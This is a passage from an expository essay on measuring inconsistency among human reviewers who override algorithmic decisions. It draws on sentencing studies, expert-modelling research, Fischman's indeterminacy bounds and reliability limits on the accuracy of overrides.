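Research on sentencing is much better documented. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment that federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont carried out on themselves. Fifty judges each received about 30 presentence reports, five a week. Probation officers prepare these reports on convicted offenders. The first 20 were real reports with altered names, places and dates, and the organisers chose them to represent the courts' ordinary work.

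In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the offender should go to prison. In an extortion case, the most severe sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient was three years. A few eccentric judges can't account for the disagreement, because even without the five most severe and the five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20.

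To find out whether some judges were harsher than others, Partridge and Eldridge took 13 of the cases and ranked the sentences in each from 1 (most severe) to 50 (most lenient). A judge who was always in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges came within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. Only three judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that such judges contributed little to the disparity.

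In noise-audit terms, the judges showed a little level noise and a great deal of pattern noise. Some of the apparent pattern noise may have been occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each offender only once. In the Contagious interview, Kahneman explains the pattern noise by saying that different things shock different judges.

Two additional cases resembled the situation of a reviewer who sees an algorithm's recommendation. Half the judges received a report in which the probation office recommended a sentence, and the other half received the same report without the recommendation. The judges who saw the recommendation chose the recommended sentence slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their sentences were not noticeably closer together. This is weak evidence that recommendations do not affect noise, because the test had too few judges to detect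 any but large effects and the recommendation came from a fictitious officer whom none of them had learned to trust.

The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and Partridge and Eldridge thought the judges had probably taken less care than in court. They still considered the disparity a reasonably good approximation of real sentencing, partly because experienced judges disagreed roughly as much when the offences were familiar. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, a study of refugee appeals, repeats the worry about hypothetical cases but says their results anticipate his own.

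*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a later national survey, measured how much of the variation came from the judges. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same 16 invented offenders, using a card that gave seven facts about each one, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's record and the amount of money involved. The researchers then divided the variance in the sentences much as an auditor would.

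| Decision | Differences between cases | Judges' overall severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The first column is roughly the reliability of each decision. The interactions are mostly pattern noise, plus any occasion noise. For prison terms, the largest interaction arose because judges disagreed about how bank robbery compared with fraud. The decision whether to imprison most resembles an override because it has only two answers. Its reliability was about 0.37, and a judge's general severity accounted for only 10 of the 63 points of variance that did not come from the cases.

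These percentages are less precise than they look. The cards used extreme contrasts, such as under $1,000 against over $100,000, or no record against 12 arrests and four convictions. Ordinary cases differ less, so the survey may overstate how much judges have in common. But the judges had only seven facts and may have filled the gaps differently, which would exaggerate their disagreement. Clancy and colleagues treat the figures as indicators, not exact measures, of disparity in real courts.

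*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, 2021), a newspaper essay Kahneman wrote with his co-authors, gives a simpler figure for sentencing. Two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years when the average sentence was seven years. That average matches the 84 months in the 1979 survey, so the comparison probably comes from that survey.

### Models that outperform the judges they imitate

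Audits measure how much experts differ, but they don't show whether an expert's departures from routine make decisions better or worse. Psychologists have studied this by building statistical models of individual experts. They collect many of one expert's judgements, together with the facts the expert saw, and fit a formula that predicts the judgements from the facts. They don't use the correct answers to fit the formula, so it only summarises how the expert usually weighs the facts. They then compare both the expert's judgements and the formula's predictions with the correct answers.

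In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a well-known comparison of 29 clinicians with formulas that imitated their judgments. The clinicians had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using the personality-test scores of 861 people. The formulas were generally slightly more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. In a 1979 review of this and similar studies, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that formulas with randomly chosen weights did about as well, at 0.30, as long as each score counted in the right direction. The formulas' advantage therefore seems to come more from applying any sensible rule consistently than from capturing the clinicians' particular wisdom.

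A copy can outperform the original because each of the expert's judgements consists of the formula's prediction plus a departure from it. The departure may reflect a passing mood or an insight that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the correct answers and 0.8 with the expert's judgements. If the departures are pure noise, the expert's own correlation with the correct answers will be only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the expert to match the formula, the departures would need a correlation of about 0.17 with the correct answers. If the expert does worse than the formula, the departures fall below that level. They may still contain some information, but not enough to make up for the noise.

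Other comparisons between experts and rules support the same conclusion. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues count several hundred over 60 years, covering predictions from the life expectancy of cancer patients to the success of graduate students. Algorithms were more accurate in about half and roughly tied with the professionals in the rest. Even a rule that gives equal weight to six or eight obviously relevant facts is often about as accurate as a model fitted to outcomes. Sibony told Contagious that "mindless consistency actually beats mindful inconsistency", although he called the improvement from such simple rules modest and expected a much larger one from modern AI.

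An override is also a departure from a rule, so this research suggests that most overrides are noise. The comparison isn't exact, because Goldberg's clinicians saw the same scores that went into the formulas, whereas a benefits reviewer may have read a letter that was not an input to the algorithm. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues reply that simple algorithms often outperform experts even when the experts have more information. That is a good reason to doubt a reviewer who claims special insight, but it is a generalisation across many fields. An office would still have to find out whether its own claimants' letters contain anything that should change a decision.

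### Giving the machine the last word

Kahneman applied this reasoning to overrides at a conference in April 2018. According to Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he said that an organisation can combine people and machines "provided that machines have the last word". He argued that people who may override an algorithm do so too often, relying on impressions that are biased, inaccurate and noisy, and that this makes the decisions less accurate. He made an exception for emergencies, which he said are rare. For example, a bank employee could override an algorithm's approval of a loan after noticing that the borrower has a past arrest for fraud.

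In 2016, he and his co-authors had written that people must retain ultimate control of algorithms and that managers should be able to override them in clear-cut cases. In practice, this advice is nearly the same as giving machines the last word, though it sounds like the opposite. Both statements allow the bank to stop the fraudulent loan but give little support to a reviewer who reverses a suspension because the claimant's letter made a good impression.

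A noise audit can check whether an office follows this advice. Overrides of this kind should be few, and a second reviewer should repeat nearly all of them, because almost any employee who saw the arrest record would stop the loan. In the worked example above, reviewers overrode 20 percent of decisions and a second reviewer repeated only 40 percent of those overrides, so few of them can have been clear-cut emergencies. Kahneman would presumably advise that office to let most of the algorithm's recommendations stand.

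He wanted to keep some of what people notice. He thought people can contribute impressions and judgements that a machine can't produce, but are poor at combining information reliably. A benefits office could therefore ask the reviewer to rate how well a letter explains a gap in earnings, and have the algorithm include the rating in its score. Her private information would then carry the same weight for every claimant. Her ratings could still be noisy, so the office would need to audit those too.

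Sibony told Contagious that the book does not recommend replacing all human judgement. For many important decisions the data don't exist, and people on trial want a human judge. In the European Union, an office that uses a high-risk system would also have to comply with Article 14. It could presumably discourage overrides through its guidance, but it couldn't take away the reviewer's power to make them. Where outcomes are available, as they are for some bail decisions, researchers can test Kahneman's claim that overrides make decisions less accurate.

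### Whether each case has one right answer

Calculating a minimum error rate assumes that every case has one right answer. This is reasonable for medical diagnosis and close enough for insurance, where an underwriter's prices will eventually prove too high or too low on average. The assumption fits sentencing less well. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge in their experiment could probably give "a rational and consistent explanation" of his sentences, although the explanations would have to differ from judge to judge.

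Clancy and colleagues found one source of those differences. They asked each judge what the sentence was meant to achieve in four of the 16 cases. In 12 of the 16, no goal had majority support. Where the goal made a clear difference to the prison term, judges who wanted to rehabilitate the offender usually gave the shortest terms, and those who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes usually gave the longest. If the law permits both goals, two judges can give different sentences without either being wrong. An auditor who calls their disagreement "unwanted" assumes that the court should pursue only one goal.

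Kahneman and his co-authors have two replies. First, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues accept that some disagreement is normal in a matter of judgement, but they object to disagreement far beyond what an organisation's own managers would tolerate. Second, the offender's sentence still depends on which judge he happens to get. Partridge and Eldridge define disparity in this way, without reference to a correct sentence.

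The second reply is persuasive as a point about fairness, but it no longer supports the claim that inconsistency is error. A court could end the lottery by adopting any uniform rule, including a bad one. A benefits office could treat its claimants alike by confirming every recommendation, even if the algorithm was wrong about many of them. Kahneman's advice to let the machine decide depends on the machine being more accurate, and a machine can be more accurate only where there is a right answer.

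Many offices will have both kinds of case. If two reviewers disagree about whether the database recorded a claimant's income correctly, one of them has made a mistake, but there may be more than one acceptable answer to whether her hardship is serious enough to justify continuing the payment. An auditor who combines both kinds of disagreement into a single inconsistency rate, and then halves it to get a minimum error rate, will count some legitimate decisions as errors.

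## The view that reviewers may differ for good reasons

Offices have people check an algorithm's decisions in the hope that they will notice things it misses, and reviewers who notice different things will sometimes decide the same case differently. On this view, a high inconsistency rate doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. A reviewer may have information or training that her colleagues lack. The rules may permit more than one outcome, or the algorithm may send reviewers only the hardest cases.

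### Private information and the broken leg

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who favored statistical prediction, described a case where a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, so a sensible person would disregard its prediction here.

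A benefits reviewer can make the same kind of discovery. Suppose she phones a claimant about an unexplained deposit and learns that it was an insurance payout for a house fire, which doesn't count under the office's rules. She correctly overrides the suspension, but a colleague who hadn't phoned would have confirmed it.

People who treat inconsistency as error accept this example but doubt that reviewers find many such cases. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) sorted comparisons of people and formulas by the information each had. The formulas usually predicted better, even when the people had all the formula's information and more. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers met the prisoners, read their records and rated their prospects. No rating correlated above 0.06 with whether the prisoner got into trouble in the year after release.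 A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22. Both correlations are weak, but the interviews don't seem to have helped. The study could follow only prisoners whom the board had released, so it didn't test how well the interviewers identified those who should stay in prison.

Dawes also tested his own colleagues on the graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon. He told them that a formula would screen out weak applicants, then secretly passed along any low scorers who seemed to have a particular strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Each had a strength comparable to that of some applicant above the cut-off. A reviewer who reads one file at a time could easily mistake an ordinary fact for a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding the formula.

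There are exceptions, mostly in medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients made better predictions than a score calculated from their measurements. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the specialist may have noticed something the score left out, but add that a later version of the score outperformed such judgements. They advise adding the experts' extra factors to the formula and testing whether those factors predict anything. Some reviewers seem to use private information well in live work, so an office shouldn't assume that its own reviewers can't.

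Private information can't explain the disagreement in a noise audit, because every reviewer sees the same unchanging file. The insurance underwriters and the federal judges in the Second Circuit study also worked from identical documents, so none of their disagreement came from one person knowing a decisive fact about a case that the others didn't.

An audit that uses frozen files can't measure how much reviewers' private information is worth. Live decisions might be more consistent than decisions on frozen files, because a telephone call can settle a question that the file leaves open, or less consistent, because one reviewer makes the call and another doesn't. An office that finds an inconsistency rate of 24 percent on frozen files can't tell from that figure whether its live decisions are more or less consistent.

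### Different expertise

Reviewers who see the same frozen file still bring different knowledge to it. A former payroll clerk may recognise a strange payment as holiday pay when everyone else takes it for undeclared income. If she is the only one of ten reviewers to override the automated decision, she will look like an outlier even though she has understood the file correctly.

Fischman's working paper *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, which a journal published in 2014, gives an extreme example. Two judges decide every case wrongly and in exactly the same way, so their inconsistency rate is zero. A third judge then joins the court and decides every case correctly. If the three share the cases equally, a third of the decisions are right, but two judges chosen at random disagree two-thirds of the time. An auditor who measured only inconsistency would conclude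 that the court had become worse.

Defenders of the error view can partly answer this. In the hypothetical office where accountants catch ten income errors and nurses catch ten medical ones, an accountant and a nurse disagree on 20 cases in every 100. In each of those cases one of them is wrong, as Kahneman and his co-authors would expect. But the reviewer who is wrong is always the one who confirmed the automated decision, so a manager who responded to the audit by discouraging overrides would make the decisions worse.

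It is harder to say how often a dissenting expert is right, and the evidence from psychology isn't encouraging. Dawes and colleagues describe research that divides an expert's judgements into three parts. The first follows a simple weighted sum of the facts, the second is random, and the third is stable but doesn't fit the weighted sum. Any special insight into how the facts fit together should appear in the third part, but studies have consistently found that this part is unrelated to accuracy. The studies used only facts that researchers could code as numbers, so they don't rule out insight from material such as a claimant's letter.

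An experiment with baseball fans came closer to a test of overrides. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick the winners of an annual most valuable player award, and told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested overrides in only a few settings.

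Another study supports Kahneman's point that people can notice useful things but combine them poorly. Pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

If one reviewer knows payroll well, the office could send her every case with an unusual payment instead of leaving it to chance whether she gets them. Differences in expertise are a good reason to have several reviewers look at the same file, but they don't justify giving each file to one reviewer at random.

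### Rules that permit more than one outcome

Many decisions depend partly on standards that don't settle every case, unlike the question of whether a payment is holiday pay. To receive asylum in the United States, for example, a person must have suffered persecution or have a "well-founded fear" of it, on grounds such as religion or political opinion. Fischman suggests that judges may interpret "well-founded fear" differently, and that some are more willing than others to believe an applicant's story.

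In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that the outcome of an asylum claim depended largely on which official decided it. Legomsky responded in the same journal with *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*. He asked whether the system could become consistent without sacrificing too much, and concluded that it mostly could not. He argues that large disparities will persist as long as adjudicators are human, the subject arouses strong feelings and legislators can't foresee every situation.

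Legomsky supports several measures that would help a little, including more detailed rules, better hiring and publishing each adjudicator's approval rate. Approval quotas and punishment for adjudicators who stray too far from the average might make a dramatic difference, but he considers these especially bad ideas. They would mainly threaten adjudicators' independence. A judge who fears dismissal for granting too many claims has a reason to refuse the next one, whatever its merits. According to *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), an account of the article by his own university, Washington University in St. Louis, he worried that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing the outliers.

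Legomsky doesn't claim that inconsistency is harmless, and an applicant who lost her case because of the judge she drew may not care that the judge was independent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues open their article with Robert Jackson's remark to Congress in 1940 that it is repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend on the personality of the judge who happens to hear the case. But according to Fischman, they also oppose bureaucratic controls and would prefer better screening and training of judges and closer scrutiny on appeal. Fischman objects that better training should reduce mistakes, but if the law leaves a case open, it isn't obvious why a better-trained judge or an appeal court should be the one to choose the outcome.

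Legomsky's argument is weaker for a benefits office. An asylum judge's independence protects applicants from political pressure, whereas a reviewer is an employee whose managers can legitimately tell her how to use the office's discretion. The argument still applies when managers want recommendations confirmed to save money or time. If they discipline anyone who overrides more often than average, reviewers will learn to confirm, and the override power that Article 14 requires will go unused. Either way, the argument gives an office a reason to tolerate noise, because removing it can do harm, but it gives no reason to think that inconsistent overrides carry information.

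Rules can leave room for judgment by accident as well as by design. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed staff who administer risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. In Virginia the score depends partly on whether the defendant has a job. One officer explained that the training defines this as working 20 hours a week or being the main carer for a child or relative. He counted people without tax paperwork, because he thought the point was whether work gave their time some structure. A stricter officer could read the same definition and leave them out, so the two would give the same defendant different scores, and perhaps different recommendations, before either considered an override. An audit that holds the score fixed would miss this disagreement.

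A clearer definition could fix much of this, and a pretrial manager in another state told Riley that she wanted one. The US Social Security Administration similarly introduced a grid for disability decisions in 1978, which it justified partly as a way to make adjudicators more consistent. Defining when a claimant's hardship is serious enough to continue a payment is harder, because the office may have left that question open on purpose.

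### How much error open rules can excuse

If two reviewers disagree, either the rules leave the case open or at least one reviewer is wrong. Fischman uses this to calculate how much error must remain for any given level of indeterminacy (the share of cases the rules leave open).

Suppose the rules require an override in a share *v* of cases and allow either decision in a further share *i*. A reviewer who never makes a mistake overrides all of the first group and any number of the second, so her override rate *p* must lie between *v* and *v* + *i*. If *p* is lower, she wrongly confirmed at least *v* − *p* of the cases. If *p* is higher, she wrongly overrode at least *p* − *v* − *i*. The auditor doesn't know *v*, so he tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the lowest average error across all reviewers. The method requires cases to be assigned to reviewers at random, because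 otherwise their override rates could differ only because their cases did.

In the worked example, half of the reviewers override 10 percent of cases and half override 30 percent. Assume that each half decides the same number of cases and that every case has one right answer. If 20 percent of cases deserve an override, the first half must wrongly confirm at least 10 percent of their cases, and the second half must wrongly override at least 10 percent of theirs. If only 10 percent deserve one, the first half could be right every time, but the second half would be wrong in at least 20 percent of their cases. The minimum average error rate is 10 percent in both scenarios, and no other share of deserved overrides would lower it, so at least 10 percent of all decisions are wrong.

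If instead no reviewer ever makes a mistake, rates of 10 and 30 percent must both be permissible, so at least 20 percent of cases are open. Between these extremes, the minimum error rate falls by one percentage point for every two-point increase in the share of open cases. If 10 percent of cases are open, for example, at least 5 percent of decisions are wrong.

An office can calculate these minimums, and similar limits on the inconsistency rate, using only the reviewers' override rates from its live records. But override rates don't show who overrides which case. A noise audit can set a tighter minimum because it collects several decisions on each case. In the earlier example, 60 percent of reviewers override each case in a contentious fifth of the caseload, and 10 percent override each of the others. If every case has one right answer, the error rate is lowest when the majority is always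 right. Then 40 percent of decisions on the contentious cases and 10 percent of decisions on the others are wrong, or 16 percent overall. Halving the inconsistency rate gave a minimum of only 12 percent.

If the rules leave the contentious fifth of cases open, the minimum error rate falls only to 8 percent, because in every other case one reviewer in ten overrides a recommendation that the other nine would confirm. To clear every reviewer of error, an office would have to claim that the rules leave every case open. It is plausible that the rules leave a case open when reviewers split evenly on it, but much less plausible when only one in ten dissents.

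Fischman tried the method on 2,593 asylum claims from Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. If each claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims were open, meaning they had more than one acceptable answer, the minimum was 10 percent. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84 percent of the claims were open. Fischman noted in the draft that part of the statistical procedure still needed correcting, though he expected the results to change little.

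The calculation can't establish which combination of indeterminacy and error is correct, because that depends on what the law requires. But it does show what each side's view implies. If the New York judges were all applying the law correctly, for example, then the law settled no more than 16 percent of the claims.

### Close cases

Courts see an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Fischman cites an economic model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in which the parties settle the strongest and weakest claims, leaving judges with cases that could go either way. Judges could then disagree about a large share of the cases they hear, even if they would rank all potential disputes in much the same order.

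An algorithm can have the same effect. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims and the algorithm refers the 100 that are hardest for it to classify. If two reviewers would disagree on 24 of those and on only 9 of the other 900, their inconsistency rate is 24 percent on referred cases but 3.3 percent on the whole caseload. A newspaper that reported the first figure as the chance of two officials disagreeing about a claim would give a number about seven times too high.

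Whether flagged cases are close ones depends on why the algorithm flags them. A system that refers cases when its confidence is low will send people mostly close ones. The benefits algorithm described at the start flags every claim whose score passes a threshold, so its queue should contain blatant overpayments as well as doubtful ones. If closeness explains why reviewers disagree, they should disagree mainly about claims just above the threshold and agree about those far above it. An auditor can check this by comparing how much reviewers disagree at different scores.

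Even when reviewers disagree because the cases are close, that is a weak defence of their overrides. Reviewers can override only flagged cases, so their agreement on the other 900 claims has no bearing on whether those overrides carry information. A close case can also have a right answer, just as a photo finish can have a winner.

### Separating the explanations in an audit

Differences in expertise can't explain why a reviewer overrides a decision in March and confirms it when she sees the same case again in April, because her training doesn't change in a few weeks. This occasion noise accounts for 10 of the 24 points of disagreement in the worked example. Rules that allow more than one outcome could explain it, since she may have chosen a different permissible outcome each time, but few offices would want to defend a decision on that basis.

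The auditor can also group reviewers by background. In the office of accountants and nurses, all the disagreement is between the two professions. If disagreement is just as common within each group as between groups, differences in training probably aren't the cause.

Written reasons help explain the remaining disagreements. Each reviewer names the fact in the file on which she based her decision. If one reviewer cites a payslip that the other didn't mention, the auditor can wait until both decisions are locked, then show the second reviewer that reason and ask him to decide again. If he changes his mind, he had probably overlooked or misread the payslip. If both reviewers considered the payslip but disagreed about how much it mattered, the rules may allow both decisions.

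Reviewers should give reasons for confirmations as well as overrides. Virginia's pretrial officers must justify a formal override to the court in writing, but Riley found that many staff also influence the recommendation informally, for instance through the information they enter. This may leave no record. If reviewers must explain only their overrides, confirming becomes the easier choice, and they have a reason to work around the form. Written reasons are limited evidence of how a reviewer decided, because she can write a sensible justification for a decision she made on impulse.

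The auditor needs a separate exercise on live cases to test the effect of private information. Reviewers log what they learn from calls and new documents, and a second reviewer then decides each case from the file with those facts added. If second reviewers repeat the first reviewers' overrides much more often with the new facts than without them, those facts explain a good part of the overrides.

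Finally, the auditor can ask reviewers to mark, for each case, whether the rules required their decision or also permitted the opposite one. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 24 of 100 cases, and in 10 of those both say the rules required their decision. Unless the rules in fact permitted either decision, one reviewer is wrong in each of those 10 cases, so at least 10 of their 200 decisions, or 5 percent, are wrong. The other 14 disagreements may include some legitimate differences.

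Reviewers may say too often that a case has only one answer. Fischman (2021) writes in *How Many Cases Are Easy?* that many judges consider roughly 10 percent of cases hard and are often reluctant to admit that they make law in them, but that economic models of which disputes reach court predict something very different. The auditor should therefore also ask the people who wrote the office's rules whether a case has only one answer, without telling them how anyone decided it.

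## The view that agreement sets only an upper limit on information

On this view, a noise audit can only set an upper limit on how closely reviewers' overrides match the correct answers. When reviewers hardly agree, this limit is low, and no later discovery about the cases can raise it. If all reviewers override the same cases, the audit sets no limit, and an auditor knows that they share a way of deciding, but their overrides may be excellent or useless.

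People who design educational tests have long treated reliability as a separate question from whether anyone has made a mistake. Traub and Rowley (1991) point out that a test score contains no error if it is only a count of correct answers. As a measure of ability, however, it is uncertain, because the same person might have scored differently on another day. Reliability concerns this uncertainty. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) sets out three theories of reliability, including the generalizability theory that auditors use to split the variance.

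### Deriving the limit

Suppose ten reviewers decide the same frozen file, and six override while four confirm. If we code each override as 1 and each confirmation as 0, the average is 0.6. Each override is 0.4 above the average, and each confirmation is 0.6 below it. These deviations add up to zero (6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0), as deviations from an average always do.

The correct answer is also a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the case deserves an override, and it is the same for all ten reviewers. Within a case, the reviewers' deviations from the average cancel out, so they can't correlate with the correct answer. If the auditor pools every reviewer's decisions on every case, only the case averages can correlate with the correct answers, and the variance of those averages is the shared signal.

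Covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, puts this in one line:

covariance of overrides with correct answers = covariance of case averages with correct answers

A covariance can never be larger than the two standard deviations multiplied together, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the correct answers cancels, which leaves:

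correlation ≤ √(case variance / total variance) = √reliability

In the worked example, reliability was 0.25, so the pooled overrides can't correlate above 0.5 with the correct answers. They would reach 0.5 only if the wrong flags were exactly the contentious fifth of cases, where 60 percent of reviewers override. The average reviewer would then correctly override 12 of the 20 wrong flags in every 100 cases and wrongly override 8 of the other 80.

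The table gives the limit for other levels of reliability, again assuming that 20 of 100 flags are wrong and that reviewers override 20 on average.

| Reliability | Overrides that a second reviewer repeats | Limit on the correlation | Most wrong flags the average reviewer can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 23% | 0.20 | 7 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.50 | 12 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.71 | 15 of 20 |
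| 0.81 | 85% | 0.90 | 18 of 20 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

The correlation between reviewers' judgments and the correct answers can be no higher than the square root of the judgments' reliability, so the limit is higher than the reliability itself. Goldberg's clinicians had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the correct diagnoses, which a reliability of 0.08 would allow. For an office with a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, so disagreement alone can't explain why its overrides predict very little, if that is what it finds.

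The limit applies to the correlation, not to the share of overrides that are right. In the office where accountants catch ten income errors and nurses catch ten medical ones, every override is right. The reliability is 0.44, so the limit is 0.67, and the actual correlation is also 0.67. The correlation is below 1 because each reviewer misses half of the wrong flags.

The derivation assumes that each case has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who decides it, so it doesn't apply where the rules leave the outcome open. It also requires a measure of reliability that reflects the reviewers' actual work. If reviewers agree more in live work than on frozen files, the upper limit on the information in their live overrides is higher than the one estimated from the audit.

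### One reviewer's limit

Low agreement limits how accurate reviewers can be on average, but some individuals may still be very accurate. Deviations from the case average cancel out across the whole group, even if one reviewer's deviations closely follow the correct answers. Suppose that 20 percent of cases deserve an override, and that a tenth of the reviewers in a large office are always right while the rest override 20 percent of cases at random. Reliability is then 0.01, so the pooled correlation between decisions and correct answers can't exceed 0.1. It is exactly 0.1, the average of a correlation of 1 for a tenth of the reviewers and 0 for the others.

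A single reviewer's consistency with himself limits how much information his decisions can carry. His decision on a given day may differ from his usual decision on that case, but over many days those differences cancel out, as the differences between reviewers did. Only the part of his decisions that he would repeat can follow the correct answers.

In the worked example, the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.01 is level noise. A reviewer's general strictness is the same in every case, so level noise drops out when the auditor looks at one person. That leaves 0.15, of which 0.05 is occasion noise. For a reviewer with average figures, the limit is √(0.10 / 0.15), or about 0.8. Some reviewers in that office could therefore do much better than 0.5, provided others do worse.

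A noise audit can't identify the good reviewers. If everyone reviewed the same cases twice, reviewers who are always right would be perfectly consistent, but so would a reviewer who overrides the automated decision whenever the claimant's letter is typed.

The limit also rises when several reviewers decide each case and the office combines their answers. With three reviewers, the reliability of the share who override was 0.50, which raises the limit to 0.71. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages of forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex ways of combining forecasts also extract more information from them. For example, a vote among the accountants and nurses would split evenly on every wrong flag, but a rule that overrides whenever either profession objects would catch all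 20.

### Agreement without information

Fischman notes that two perfectly consistent judges could be always correct, always incorrect or anywhere in between. In his extreme example, two judges make the same mistake in every case. Their reliability is 1, so the limit on the correlation is also 1, but the actual correlation is −1. A litigant could learn the correct answer by reversing the judges' decision.

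Deference to the automated system is a more likely source of agreement that carries no information. If reviewers confirm every recommendation, the auditor can't calculate reliability, because both the case variance and the total variance are zero.

An auditor who recorded final decisions instead of overrides could miss this. Suppose the algorithm would pay some claims in the sample and suspend others, and every reviewer copies it. The decisions vary from claim to claim, but the reviewers always agree with each other, so reliability is 1. The decisions may even be fairly accurate, but all of that accuracy comes from the algorithm.

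Partial deference is harder to detect. For example, the screen might mark some recommendations as "low confidence", and reviewers might override those and confirm the rest. They would agree about which cases to override, and would probably be right more often than chance, but the office could have programmed the software to do the same thing. The second arm of the audit, in which reviewers see the files without the recommendation, would expose this because reviewers would agree less without the label.

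The second arm wouldn't expose a shared reaction to something irrelevant in the file itself, such as a well-written letter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found such habits among bail judges in a large American city. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and may override a risk algorithm. Those who predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm consistently gave too much weight to facts that predict it poorly, such as an out-of-state address. If several judges share that habit, they will tend to detain the same people, and an auditor will count their mistake as shared signal.

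The same judges were also much more likely to detain defendants who were low-risk on paper after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Angelova and colleagues treat both habits as sources of noise, but they would affect an audit's results differently. Reacting to a recent case would lower a judge's agreement with herself and with her colleagues, because the reaction depends on what she has just heard, while the weight she gives to an address could raise both kinds of agreement.

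An auditor can test whether a particular cue affects reviewers' decisions, but only if somebody has thought of that cue. Half the reviewers could receive a file with a well-written letter, and the other half the same file with a clumsy letter that states the same facts. If the first group overrides the automated decision more often, the quality of the writing has affected the reviewers' decisions.

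### The bias, information and noise model

Once the correct answers are known, researchers can measure how much of the variation in judgements is information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a method for doing this with probability forecasts. They define information as the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise as the variation that doesn't.

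They illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks a forecaster for the probability of two heads. With no other information, the forecaster should always answer 0.25. If she learns the result of the first toss, she answers 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The variance of her answers and their covariance with the outcome are then both 0.0625, so all the variation is information.

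Now suppose the researcher tells her the results of two tosses, but one of them comes from an unrelated coin and she doesn't know it. She answers 1 if both were heads and 0 otherwise. The variance of her answers rises to 0.1875, while the covariance stays at 0.0625. She has as much information as before, plus 0.125 of noise:

noise = variance of forecasts − covariance of forecasts with the outcome

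This definition of noise differs from the auditor's. If good writing leads all reviewers to override, the auditor finds no noise. Satopää and colleagues would classify the same variation as noise, because it has nothing to do with who is entitled to the money. When an accountant and a nurse each catch errors that the other misses, the auditor records pattern noise, although much of it is information about the correct answers. In the model's terms, forecasters may agree because of "shared information or shared misconceptions", and telling these apart requires data on outcomes.

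The full model works on an underlying scale without upper or lower bounds, because bias and noise are hard to separate when probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. It gives each group of forecasters one value each for bias, information and noise. A group with an information value of 1 would have all the information needed to predict every event.

Satopää and colleagues applied it to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to teams. The comparison below uses forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled.

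| Comparison | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone: untrained → trained | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| Trained: working alone → in teams | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |

The tutorial and teams both made forecasts more accurate, but only teams added information. Across the comparison groups, removing all the noise would have cut the average squared error by about half, while removing the bias or supplying all the missing information would each have cut it by about a quarter. This supports Kahneman's claim that noise is a large and neglected part of error, using a definition of noise that doesn't confuse disagreement with error. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term might include some systematic effects that the model leaves out, but simulations and other checks led them to think this was unlikely to explain the results.

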